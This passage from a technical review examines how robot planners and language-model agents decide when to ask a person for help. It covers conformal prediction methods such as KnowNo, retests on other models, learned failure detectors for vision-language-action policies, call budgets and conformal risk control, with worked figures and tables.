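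Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. Their score gave the best balance between coverage and the number of questions across a simulated task and two tasks on a real arm. When the model instead reasoned step by step before stating its confidences, it classified almost every instruction as ambiguous, and the robot often asked for help close to 100% of the time.

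Yuan and colleagues also repeated the robot experiment with letter probabilities, the kind of confidence KnowNo uses. These probabilities were higher for certain options regardless of the instruction. The researchers report that several of the methods then covered the ambiguous cases only with a looser threshold, which led to more questions about plain instructions, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

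The reported scores show how a planner can avoid needless questions. The set must include every acceptable option, so an ambiguous instruction with two good answers has a nonconformity score of at least 0.5, and nearly all such instructions scored between 0.5 and 0.7. By the usual formula, the threshold is the 69th smallest of the 80 scores, which puts the confidence cut-off between 0.3 and 0.5, low enough to keep both good answers in ambiguous cases. On the real arm, the model gave the right answer a confidence above 0.8 in most plain cases, so no wrong option could reach 0.3 in those cases.

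In the cup-sorting task, the calibrated robot succeeded in 85% of plain trials and 65% of ambiguous ones, compared with 80% and 50% for a version without calibration. The calibrated robot asked for unnecessary help in one of the 20 plain trials and none of the 20 ambiguous ones. These samples are small, and the instructions came from the same list that Yuan and colleagues used for calibration.

They also measured how much of each run a person spent intervening. The table compares their method with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and steps in at will, and EnsembleDAgger, which calls for help when several copies of the control policy disagree.

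| Task | Policy steering | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a cup | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut on a peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

These figures are shares of time steps, so they are not comparable with KnowNo's help rates. A spoken question counts as one step however much it disturbs the person. The figures show that the method reduces manual correction, but they provide little evidence of how often it interrupts.

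### Retests on other models

In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) retested KnowNo on four language models, using 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. The two instructions in a pair apply to the same scene and have almost the same wording, but one is ambiguous. For example, the ambiguous one may mention a mug when there are several, while the other names the ceramic mug. A robot should ask if the choice depends on the person's preference, but not if common sense or safety settles it.

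With Llama-3-8B, KnowNo asked questions in 52% of the unambiguous tasks and 50% of those that depended on preference. With Llama-2-7B, it asked in 58% and 56%. The trigger was therefore no better than chance at identifying the tasks that needed a question. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, KnowNo never asked. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that a model's token probabilities are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty.

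The Llama results support that conclusion, but the GPT results are harder to interpret. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the GPT models' silence to overconfidence, since these models rated their top option far above the others. Calibration is supposed to correct for this. If a model is often confidently wrong, the cut-off should fall until the robot asks nearly all the time. Yet on unambiguous tasks, the sets contained only 28% of the keywords of the intended actions with GPT-3.5 and 9% with GPT-4, against a success target of 80%. One possible reason is that the models had to choose among four options with no "not listed" option, so the right action may often have been missing. The retest is therefore weak evidence about how many questions a working guarantee would require.

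KnowNo again asked for help often on its original tasks. On 300 of them, Ivanova and colleagues found a help rate of 85% and a success rate of 79% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where Ren and colleagues had found 86% and 87% with an earlier GPT-3.5. They also tested a form of plain prompting in which the model labels its own answer "certain" or "uncertain". With this prompting, the model asked for help 99% of the time on the original tasks, but none of the models they used ever asked on the new kitchen tasks.

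## The view that one threshold per step is the wrong tool for a sequence

Unlike the planners in the last two sections, which mostly choose from a short list of options, a vision-language-action model outputs a long string of tokens that software decodes into motion. Its mistakes often build up gradually, as the arm drifts or a grasp becomes misaligned. Karli and colleagues argue that uncertainty in this kind of control is "inherently temporal", and that a trigger which reduces each step to one number and compares it with a threshold loses most of the useful information. Their trigger, which uses the whole string of tokens, raised far fewer false alarms than their conformal baselines. However, it also used a better score, which could have helped the conformal baselines too.

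### What one number leaves out

The experiment used π0-FAST, a policy that compresses a short stretch of motion into tokens. The stretch has a fixed length, but the number of tokens varies, and no token corresponds to one particular movement. For each token, the model produces a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The conformal baselines reduced these probabilities to a single value per step, either entropy or perplexity (a measure of how improbable the output was under the model's own probabilities).

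Such a summary can hide where the uncertainty lies. Suppose a step has 20 tokens, and the model is nearly certain of 19 of them (entropy 0.1 each) but very unsure of one (entropy 3). The average entropy is 0.245. A step in which every token has entropy 0.245 has the same average, although the first step may contain a real choice between two motions and the second only a little noise.

Some uncertainty also doesn't affect the task. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, give the example of a robot that learned from people who opened and closed an empty gripper at random. The robot will be very unsure whether to open or close its gripper when it holds nothing, though the choice makes no difference then. A trigger based on entropy may therefore call for help when the robot doesn't need it.

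### A trigger that reads every token

Karli and colleagues kept four measures for each token. Two are the entropy of the token's distribution and the negative logarithm of the probability of the chosen token. The other two start from the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, and treat them as amounts of evidence. Aleatoric uncertainty is meant to capture ambiguity in the situation itself, and epistemic uncertainty gaps in what the model knows. With α₁ to α_K as the K largest logits, the epistemic measure is

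EU = K / Σ(α_k + 1).

If the two leading tokens both have logits of 10, they are equally probable, and EU is 2/22, or 0.09. If both have logits of 1, they are still equally probable, but EU is 2/4, or 0.5. Converting the logits to probabilities removes this difference.

A small transformer (a neural network that can relate any token in a string to any other) takes the four measures for every token in a step and outputs a help score between 0 and 1. It has about 300,000 parameters. This version uses the sequence of tokens within a step but no information from earlier steps.

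The researchers trained one version of it on the expert's step labels described earlier and a second on episode labels, which record only whether the whole run succeeded. The second version combines the scores of all the steps in a run using a formula that roughly takes the highest score. This assumes that a failed run contains at least one step where the robot should have asked for help. Episode labels take less effort to collect and are more objective, but they don't show which step went wrong.

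The data came from a robot arm in a toy kitchen, run by π0-FAST after further training on demonstrations from that kitchen. The in-distribution set had 160 runs of four tasks, such as lifting a carrot or putting a pot in the sink. Another 469 runs of the same tasks used new object positions and orientations and some unfamiliar objects. The researchers calibrated the conformal baselines to their 20% limit on misses twice, once on step labels and once on episode labels.

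The next table gives the in-distribution results, judged against the expert's step labels. The last column is a derivation from the other three.

| Trigger | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | False-alarm rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy baseline, calibrated on steps | 0.818 | 0.323 | 0.484 | 64% |
| Entropy baseline, calibrated on episodes | 0.763 | 0.324 | 0.502 | 60% |
| Transformer trained on steps | 0.784 | 0.800 | 0.887 | 7% |
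| Transformer trained on episodes | 0.185 | 0.853 | 0.762 | 1% |

To derive the false-alarm rates, write q for the share of steps that need help, R for recall, P for precision and A for accuracy. Misses make up q(1 − R) of all steps, and false alarms make up qR(1/P − 1). Together they account for all the errors, 1 − A, which gives

q = (1 − A) / (R/P + 1 − 2R).

The baseline calibrated on steps (0.516/1.897) and the transformer trained on steps (0.113/0.412) both give 27%, as expected, because they were evaluated on the same steps. The last column is the false alarms divided by the share of steps that didn't need help. The results are approximate because the published figures are averages over ten splits of the data.

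The two triggers caught about the same share of the steps that needed help, so a stricter recall target doesn't explain why the baseline interrupted about nine times as many harmless steps. The perplexity baseline did slightly worse than the entropy one.

### When the unit is a whole run

When scored against episode labels, the entropy baseline calibrated on steps had a recall of 1.000, and its accuracy and precision were both 0.450. This happens when a trigger flags every episode, because it is then right only when the episode fails. The published alarm counts and rates imply about 15 steps per run, and a trigger that fires at more than two-thirds of steps will almost certainly fire at least once in a run of that length.

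Karli and colleagues calibrated on episode labels, scoring each episode by its highest step uncertainty. A failed episode counts as caught if any step exceeds the threshold, so the threshold can be much higher than one that has to catch most of the individual bad steps.

In an analysis of timing, this version of the baseline fired less often than the transformer trained on steps. In successful runs, it fired at 3.1% of steps and the transformer at 4.7%. Karli and colleagues say the step-trained transformer often over-intervenes. In failed runs, the baseline fired at 11.8% of steps and the transformer at 47.2%, and the transformer's first alarm came earlier, at about the sixth step instead of the seventh.

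These rates seem inconsistent with the table above, where the same baseline's recall and precision imply that it fired at about 64% of all steps. The two analyses can't have used the same threshold on the same kind of data. When the researchers moved the objects or introduced new ones, the baseline calibrated on episodes, which asked for help sparingly, caught only 9.7% of the steps that needed help. The baseline calibrated on steps still had high recall on these runs, but it raised many false alarms, and its accuracy was close to chance. Moving or adding objects also voids the conformal guarantee, because the calibration and test runs are no longer exchangeable.

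Low recall over steps does less harm if one call for help is enough to rescue a run. The transformer averaged seven alarms per failed run, but a person who took over at the first would be interrupted only once. The share of runs with at least one interruption may matter more to someone who supervises a robot, and we can estimate it from Karli and colleagues' results on all 629 runs.

| Trigger | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged (derived) |
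|---|---|---|
| Entropy baseline, calibrated on steps | 100% | 100% |
| Entropy baseline, calibrated on episodes | 80% | about 60% |
| Transformer trained on steps | 97% | about 65% |
| Transformer trained on episodes | 81% | about 30% |

The fairest comparison is between the second and fourth rows, because both triggers caught about 80% of failures. The transformer halved the false alarms, a much smaller advantage than it had on single steps. The transformer trained on steps looks far more cautious here than in the first table because it had about 15 chances to fire in each run. Its false-alarm rate per step was about 13% on these 629 runs, but it interrupted roughly two out of three runs that would have succeeded anyway. Some of those interruptions may still have been useful, because a run can succeed after a step that an expert would call a mistake.

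Karli and colleagues also tested their triggers on 500 simulated runs by a second copy of π0-FAST, trained on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Without retraining, a transformer trained on step labels from all the real runs caught 72% of the failed simulated runs with 85% precision. The patterns it had learned were therefore not specific to one kitchen or one copy of the policy.

### Is the fault in the threshold or in the score?

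Karli and colleagues conclude that temporal models predict the need for help much better than single-value thresholds, "such as in Conformal Prediction". But their transformer also outputs a single value per step, which the robot compares with a threshold. A designer could choose that threshold by conformal prediction, taking the transformer's help scores on held-out steps that needed help and setting the threshold so that about 80% of those scores exceed it. Since the transformer caught 78% of such steps, the threshold would have to drop only slightly, and the false-alarm rate would probably stay close to 7%.

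The conformal baseline met its recall target. Its false alarms came from using entropy as the score, which hardly separates harmless steps from the others. An uninformative score would flag 82% of harmless steps to catch 82% of the others, and entropy flagged 64%. These results are strong evidence against average entropy as a score but weak evidence against conformal thresholds.

The comparison also changed several things at once. The transformer used four measures instead of one, kept the tokens separate and learned from thousands of examples which patterns precede trouble, while the baseline used its labels only to set a threshold. A simple classifier trained on the averages of the four measures would help show how much of the gain came from the order and position of the tokens.

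*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the score because it calibrates different scores in the same way. Its robot, which also runs on π0-FAST, looks up similar expert demonstrations at each step before it acts. When the robot asks for help, a separately trained expert policy supplies the action. The researchers run the calibration tasks at each candidate threshold and count the failures. They keep the thresholds with few enough failures to rule out, with high confidence, a failure rate above the target, and then choose the one at which the robot asks for help least. This method, called risk control, is closely related to conformal prediction and limits the rate of failed tasks directly.

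One of their scores is the entropy of the robot's actions. Another is the distance between the current camera image and the images in the demonstrations. The third comes from a small network trained to estimate how far the robot's action is from an expert's. They tested all three on LIBERO, along with a robot that asked for help at random steps.

| When the robot asks | Steps with a request | Tasks completed |
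|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 62.8% |
| At random steps | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| Image distance above threshold | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| Action entropy above threshold | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| Estimated error above threshold | 49.0% | 72.0% |

With the same calibration method, the robot made about a sixth fewer requests for help using the learned score than using entropy, and it completed slightly more tasks. This supports the view that the score matters, but it also shows that a better score may leave a great deal of caution in place, since the robot still asked for help at half of its steps. On the longest tasks, it asked at 66.3% of steps and completed only 42.7% of tasks. The learned score is a single number per step, based on the current input and the retrieved demonstrations, so the improvement did not require the robot to track its uncertainty over time.

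### How much memory adds

A recurrent network carries information forward from step to step, so it can detect a pattern that builds up over several steps. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested this on π0-FAST, using AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one. A score no better than chance gets 50%. On LIBERO tasks left out of training, the average entropy of the tokens scored 46% and a running average scored 55%. A recurrent network given the policy's token outputs, but not its internal state, scored 83%, so the token outputs contained a good deal of information that was lost in the entropy averages.

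That result alone doesn't show that memory matters, because the recurrent network also learned from runs with known outcomes. The same study tested networks that read the policy's internal state. Trained with the same standard method, one without memory scored 85.5% on the unseen LIBERO tasks and a recurrent one scored 85.9%. Apparently the internal state at a single step can contain most of what a network needs to predict failure.

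The results were weaker on a real arm, where the recurrent network that read token outputs scored 57% on unseen tasks. The best score, 68%, came from a recurrent network that read the internal state and learned by temporal differences. This method trains the prediction at each step to match the prediction at the next, and the last prediction to match the outcome:

loss = Σ (f(t) − f(t+1))² + (f(T) − y)².

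Here f(t) is the predicted chance of success at step t, T is the last step, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With ordinary training, the same recurrent network scored 57%. But the temporal-difference method lowered the score of the network without memory from 59% to 51%. The results on the real arm are some evidence that both memory and a training method suited to sequences help.

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) support Karli and colleagues' finding that labels for single steps are valuable, but they again find little need for memory. They watched 500 simulated runs of each of three policies and marked when each run first went wrong. Their detector first learns from rough warning signs in the robot's actions, such as freezing or abrupt changes of plan. A person then labels the steps of a small share of the training runs, those on which the detector is least certain.

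On unseen tasks with π0-FAST, the version without memory separated good steps from bad ones with an AUC of 85.8%, and the recurrent version reached 84.4%. Earlier detectors trained only on episode labels scored 81.9% without memory and 65.2% with recurrence. Step labels alone did not help much. With the same labelling budget but without the first stage of training or the selection of uncertain runs, the version without memory scored 78.6% and the recurrent version 73.1%.

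Several of these projects combine a learned score with a conformal threshold. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and *SAFE* (2025), whose detector uses the policy's internal state, let the threshold vary over the course of a run, so a score that is normal late in a task can raise an alarm if it appears early. These thresholds are set from successful runs, so they limit false alarms but not missed failures. A fixed threshold can also work if the score takes earlier steps into account. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed threshold calibrated against both false alarms and missed failures. These designs suggest that sequence models and conformal thresholds can work together, with the model producing the score and calibration setting how high it must be before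 the robot stops.

### A call budget in place of a guarantee

A designer can also keep one threshold per step and give up the guarantee. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that work in text. Its agent uses a small, cheap model by default and a large, expensive one as backup. At each step, the small model reasons and then picks a command. If its uncertainty about the command exceeds the threshold, the large model reasons afresh and chooses instead.

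The researchers first checked where in the model's output uncertainty best indicates a mistake. They recorded 2,411 steps by Qwen3-80B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge each step. GPT-5.2 marked 856 steps (36%) as mistakes, such as searching the same place again for no reason. The perplexity of the chosen command separated good steps from mistakes with an AUC of 68%, compared with 62% for the perplexity of the reasoning before it. The average entropy of the command's tokens did slightly better, with an AUC of 71%. A single average therefore works better here than the entropy averages did with π0-FAST, perhaps because the output is one short command from a list.

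Calibration then sets how often the agent asks for help. Piatrashyn and colleagues used 100 practice episodes to choose a threshold that would give about five calls per episode. This procedure doesn't limit how many mistakes the agent misses, so it offers no coverage guarantee. But the designer chooses the number of interventions directly, and a poor score can't increase it, as it can when the designer fixes recall. In the main test the agent made 3.6 calls per episode, fewer than planned, partly because each call changes the situations the small model handles afterwards.

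The results below are for 400 ALFWorld episodes, with perplexity as the measure of uncertainty and GPT-5.2 as the large model.

| Agent | Success | Calls to GPT-5.2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
| With calls at random steps | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| With calls when uncertain | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | about $45 |

The combined agent matched GPT-5.2 with about 15% as many calls and at little more than a third of the cost. But calls at random steps achieved most of the gain. The remaining difference of 3.8 percentage points is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. In MiniGrid, a simple maze-like world, the agent succeeded in 95.0% of episodes with 697 calls, compared with 93.0% with 892 random calls. Both fell short of GPT-5.2 alone, which succeeded in 99.0%.

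The timing of calls to the large model gives some support to the view that a threshold on each step misses how trouble develops. In ALFWorld, most calls came late in the episode. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model grows more uncertain as it continues a failing course of action. The threshold therefore tends to trigger a call after the agent has gone wrong, whereas a score that tracked the whole episode might have triggered one sooner. Late calls also cost more because the large model has to read a longer history, which is why the agent that called when uncertain cost more than the one that called at random.

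The budget limits calls for help by letting many mistakes through. If the small model keeps making mistakes at 36% of its steps, an agent that defers at 15% of steps can catch at most about two-fifths of them. This is tolerable in ALFWorld, because an agent that searches the wrong cupboard can usually try another. Where one mistake can break something, a designer might insist on catching 80% of them, as Karli and colleagues did. As a rough calculation, if the perplexity scores of good and bad steps followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 68% would mean flagging about 56% of the good steps to catch 80% of the bad ones. The agent would then call for help at nearly two-thirds of its steps.

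## The view that coverage is the wrong thing to guarantee

How many mistakes an agent can tolerate depends on how much harm they do. A coverage guarantee counts every miss equally, and an agent that acts only when one option remains will ask for help with the others still in play, whatever is at stake. Some researchers therefore want to calibrate the agent's decisions to keep losses low, rather than guarantee that a set contains the truth. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) calls the demand for coverage of every outcome "excessive" for many decision systems.

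### Cheap mistakes and ruinous ones

Suppose a household robot is putting away a mug and assigns a confidence of 0.55 to one cupboard and 0.45 to another. With a cut-off of 0.15, both cupboards stay in the prediction set, so the robot asks. If answering takes the person ten seconds and moving a misplaced mug takes fifteen, the robot should have guessed the first cupboard, since that would take up 0.45 × 15 = 6.75 seconds on average.

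Suppose a software agent has to delete an old backup and assigns a probability of 0.9 to one folder and 0.1 to another. Only the first clears the same cut-off, so the agent deletes it without asking. If a wrong deletion would destroy a hundred hours of work, the expected loss is ten hours, and the agent should have asked its ten-second question.

In general, with confidence p in the best action, a cost L if that action is wrong and a cost c for a question, acting alone is cheaper when

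(1 − p) × L < c.

The robot should put the mug away at any confidence above a third, and the agent should delete the folder only above 0.99997, so no single cut-off suits both. But these thresholds assume that the confidences are true probabilities, and KnowNo's success guarantee does not need that assumption. It is hard to account for the consequences of each decision without it.

A robot can avoid some needless questions even without a measure of how bad each mistake would be, because different readings of an instruction can lead to the same action. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham et al., 2024) describes a robot that sorts items into three bins by a rule it has to infer from a person's example. A model scores the rules the person may have in mind, and a planner finds the best action under each. "Vegetables" and "produce" both send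 a carrot to the same bin, so the robot adds their confidence scores together and asks only if the remaining rules lead to different actions. The designer can also limit several risks at once, such as the rates of failure and of asking for help. The method needed 5–30% less human help than the baselines. A robot using it would still ask about the mug, because the two cupboards require different actions.

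### Limiting the expected loss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace coverage with a loss, a number that says how bad an outcome is and that never exceeds some maximum B. The system has a setting λ, and a higher λ means more caution, such as larger sets or more questions. For each of N calibration examples, the designer works out the loss at every setting. The method then picks the least cautious λ for which

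(L₁(λ) + … + L_N(λ) + B) / (N + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is now the average loss that the user tolerates. If the examples and the new case are exchangeable, and if more caution never increases the loss on any of them, the expected loss on the new case is at most ε.

The extra B is the largest possible loss, used in place of the new case's unknown loss. A designer who knew that loss could choose the least cautious setting whose average loss over all N + 1 cases is at most ε. The new case is equally likely to be any of the N + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most ε. Using B instead gives a setting at least as cautious, which cannot raise the loss, so the bound still holds.

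Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the truth and 0 otherwise. With N = 19 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows one miss among the calibration examples, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, as before. The general method adds little caution of its own, because the expected loss is at least ε − 2B/(N+1) if the losses change smoothly enough with λ. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of a polyp's pixels that an image model missed, and the result was 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

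For an agent that can ask for help, the loss can be the damage from a mistake it makes acting alone, and zero when it asks. If a ruinous mistake counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0.01, then with 99 calibration tasks and ε = 0.02, the losses on those tasks may total at most 1. That allows one ruinous mistake, or a harmless mistake on every task, so an agent that makes only harmless mistakes never has to ask. A coverage guarantee at the same error level would allow only one mistake, ruinous or harmless.

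This method needs a lot of calibration data when disasters are possible, even if they are rare. Its formula can hold only if B/(N+1) is at most ε. If the worst mistake loses a hundred hours (B) and the user tolerates an average loss of 15 seconds per task (ε), the designer needs about 24,000 calibration tasks (N). With fewer, no setting satisfies the formula, so the method falls back on the most cautious one and the agent asks for help every time.

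Weighting mistakes by the damage they do is also not enough if the trigger still depends only on confidence. A few ruinous mistakes in the calibration data would then raise the confidence threshold for every task, and the robot would go back to asking about mugs. The trigger must also depend on the stakes of each task, for example by comparing λ with an estimate of the expected damage. That estimate is 6.75 seconds for the mug and ten hours for the backup, so with any λ between the two, the robot would ask about the backup but not the mug. As with confidence scores, the bound on the average loss holds even if the estimates are poor, though the agent will then ask more than it needs to.

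The loss also can't simply include a penalty for each question, because that penalty rises with caution. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the loss can rise with λ, the caution setting, the method may fail, with an expected loss close to the maximum. They fix this by replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. If the agent's most cautious setting is to ask every time, with a penalty of c per question, the replaced loss is never below c, so the user can't require an average loss lower than that of asking every time. In practice, the method limits the damage, and the number of questions depends on the quality of the trigger.

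Researchers are still working on the restriction that loss must fall as caution increases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof in two and finds that the guarantee needs only a form of stability, roughly that adding or removing one example hardly changes the result. A loss that falls with caution is one way to ensure this stability. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares the remedy above with a milder one that corrects only the average loss. The milder version gives a lower risk curve but lacks the small-sample correction. In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the caution setting directly controls which actions the agent chooses, and more caution can also increase loss.

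### Adjusting caution after each loss

Lekeufack and colleagues dispense with the calibration set. Their agent starts with some value of λ, which here measures boldness, and changes it after each step according to the loss ℓ, between 0 and 1, that it has just suffered:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η × (ε − ℓ(t)).

The constant η sets how fast the agent adapts. With ε = 0.05, a step without loss makes the agent slightly bolder, and a total loss makes it more cautious by 19 times that amount.

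The guarantee needs no exchangeability and holds even if an adversary picks the data. It does need a safe level of boldness λ_safe, such that an agent that stays below it for K steps has an average loss of at most ε over those steps. Then λ can never fall much below λ_safe, because the losses that push it down stop. Adding up the updates gives

average loss after t steps ≤ ε + [(λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K] / t.

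For an agent that can ask for help, a reliable person provides the safe level. But the bound takes many steps to become useful. If the agent starts 10η above the safe level and K is 5, the extra term is 15/t. After 1,000 steps, the average loss is at most 0.065. After 15 steps, about the length of the robot runs that Karli and colleagues studied, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, so the agent would have to carry λ over from one run to the next. The agent also learns from damage already done, which is acceptable for misplaced mugs, but the first wrong deletion may already cause serious harm.

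In the main experiment, a simulated robot moved across a busy crossing filmed by a drone, while a model predicted where the pedestrians would go. The conformal controller adjusted how much weight the robot gave to keeping its distance from them. The comparison planner steered the robot around prediction sets built with adaptive conformal inference, which enlarges the sets after a miss and shrinks them after a hit.

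| Planner | Time to cross | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores pedestrians | 8.6 s | Yes |
| Prediction sets, three settings | 24.7–27.2 s | Yes |
| Controller, slowest of four settings | 20.0 s | Yes |
| Controller, three faster settings | 16.2–17.4 s | No |
| Always maximally cautious | Never arrived | No |

Lekeufack and colleagues put the controller's advantage at about 29%. When the model mispredicted a pedestrian, the set-based planner enlarged its sets, often until no path was left, even if that pedestrian was far away. The controller reacted only to people who came near. The set-based planner was also less safe, partly because pedestrians sometimes walked into the robot while it was standing still. More caution led to more harm there, and the basic version of risk control assumes this does not happen. These results come from one scene with one start and one goal, so the size of the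 advantage is uncertain.

A trading simulation isolates the effect of the guarantee better because both methods used the same decision rule. The agent forms an interval for the next hour's return, buys if the whole interval is above zero, bets on a fall if it is all below zero, and otherwise does nothing. This is close to the single-option rule, with doing nothing in place of asking for help. One method tuned the interval to contain the true return 90% of the time. It lost far less than the investor's limit of 25% a year and missed gains as a result. The controller tuned the interval based on the money lost. Its losses stayed at the limit and, with a good forecast, it earned more than every strategy except one that exceeded the limit.

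When the forecast was slightly worse than useless, the controller still lost as much as the limit allowed, although an agent that did nothing would have lost nothing. The update makes the agent bolder whenever losses are below ε, whether or not bolder actions bring any benefit. An agent with a help trigger built this way would stop asking for help until its mistakes reached the permitted rate. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that they do not guarantee utility. They suggest choosing the most useful action among those with a predicted loss below λ, which would take the stakes of each decision into account.

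### What a well-designed set can do

Prediction sets have a defence against these criticisms, which is that the fault lies in how agents use them. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider an agent that wants a floor under its utility. For each input x it chooses an action a(x) and names a floor ν(x), and the floors must hold at a chosen rate:

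P( utility of a(X) ≥ ν(X) ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The agent's goal is to make the average floor as high as possible. If all it has is a prediction set with coverage of 1−ε, its best policy against the worst possible data distribution is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that an agent that knew the full distribution of the data could do no better than this max-min rule applied to the right sets.

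The optimal design for those sets starts from the highest floor that some action can achieve with probability t, for each input and each value of t. It then chooses t for each input to make the average floor as high as possible while meeting the required overall coverage. Each set contains every outcome for which the chosen action reaches its floor. Adding an outcome that the action handles well enough therefore doesn't lower the floor, however many others are in the set, whereas each option added to a KnowNo set makes a question more likely. With a finite calibration set, adjusting a single number gives these sets the required coverage.

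Under the max-min rule, asking is another action with its own utility. If moving a misplaced mug took only eight seconds and asking took ten, the robot would guess even with both cupboards in its set, because the worst outcome of guessing would be better than asking. When moving the mug takes fifteen seconds, the robot asks, although guessing would take less time on average. An agent with only the likelier backup folder in its set deletes that folder without asking. The utility floor does not limit how bad the outcome can be in the remaining ε of cases, so a designer who fears a ruinous mistake has to choose an ε smaller than the chance of making one.

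An agent that maximizes expected utility needs calibrated probabilities instead of a coverage guarantee. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, outcomes given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. The agent does best by treating calibrated forecasts as true. In the examples above, it would put the mug away and ask about the backup.

Kiyani and colleagues used chest X-rays to compare an agent that maximizes expected utility with one that acts on prediction sets. The possible conditions were normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity, and the possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. Doing nothing scored 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while ordering more tests scored 4 for the healthy patient and 8 for the one with COVID-19. The expected-utility agent had the highest average score but did nothing in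 more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. The set-based agent, at an error level of 2%, made this mistake in fewer than 10% of them, and its average score was less than 5% lower.

An expected-utility agent seems reckless here largely because the table penalizes a missed infection only lightly. If a patient is either healthy or has COVID-19, doing nothing has the higher expected score until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43%. If a missed case scored −100, that threshold would fall to about 5%.

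The X-ray test also provides little evidence about when to ask, because under that table the max-min rule orders more tests whenever the set holds more than one condition. This is in effect the single-option rule, except that lung opacity calls for tests even when it is alone in the set, so the advantage over other set-based methods must come from the sets. In a second test, on film recommendations, the rule acts even when the set holds several options. Recommending a film scored its rating minus three and not recommending it scored zero, so an agent that expects a rating of four or five can recommend the film. At an error level of 5%, the method made 75% fewer bad recommendations than the expected-utility agent, but its average score was 15% lower.

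Later work also uses sets to limit the expected loss. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) looks for the policy with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution that the coverage guarantee permits. Outcomes outside the set count towards that loss, including ruinous ones that are unlikely.

### When the action changes the outcome

In all of these cases the truth is fixed before the agent acts. The patient has COVID-19 or doesn't, whatever the doctor orders. In other cases the outcome depends on the action, as when a glass may break depending on how a robot grips it. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) extends the defence to these cases by giving each action its own set of possible outcomes. The agent again takes the action whose worst possible outcome is best.

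Even if each action's set has 90% coverage, the sets for the actions an agent chooses can have less. Suppose a robot has two grips, and each grip's set wrongly leaves out a breakage in a different 10% of cases. The omission makes that grip look safer than it is, so the robot tends to choose it, and the sets may fail for up to 20% of the grips it uses. Zheng and Jin require coverage for the outcome of whichever action the rule selects, and they prove that an agent that wants a floor on its utility then again loses nothing by relying on sets. In simulations and an email-marketing experiment, their method achieved higher utility than existing methods and kept its coverage. Asking for help is also an action with an uncertain outcome, since the result depends on what the person does next.

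### What a set leaves out

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is undefined, because the set doesn't show which of its members are more credible. For example, confidences of 0.84 and 0.16 give the same two-option set as 0.51 and 0.49. A person might treat the options as equally likely, guard against the worst, or form a judgement and then check whether it is in the set. Only guarding against the worst matches the max-min rule, and it may not suit the task. A calibrated probability has a more definite use, at least for someone with no information beyond the model's.

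The objection concerns people who read sets, but it also has some force for a robot that has the confidences and keeps only which options passed the threshold. The alternative is to use calibrated probabilities, which are hard to get because, as Hullman and colleagues note, the data required grows exponentially with the number of classes. A planner with five options needs far less data than an image classifier with a thousand, but Ren and colleagues found a letter bias in GPT-3.5, so its raw confidences can't be trusted. Even a calibrated probability can mislead if the person has information the model lacks, such as who usually drinks from the mug.

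### Agents that pay for help

The cost of help is easy to measure for language-model agents, because a call to a larger model has a price. Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, trained a small neural network to manage a cheap Llama model and the more expensive GPT-4o. In each of up to four rounds, the Llama model reasons and answers, and GPT-4o evaluates the answer and gives its own. The network then accepts either answer or starts another round. It may also keep several choices open, and the system then returns a set of answers.

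This method still guarantees coverage, but its training minimizes cost. The set must contain the right answer 90% of the time on questions that some sequence of choices could have answered correctly. The method adjusts the cut-off for keeping a choice open after each training question, so calibration happens during training. The table compares the method's cost in cents over the test questions from HotpotQA and MMLU with the costs of a network calibrated only after training and of fixed thresholds on GPT-4o's uncertainty.

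| Questions and small model | Calibrated during training | Calibrated afterwards | Fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-2-7B | 6.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
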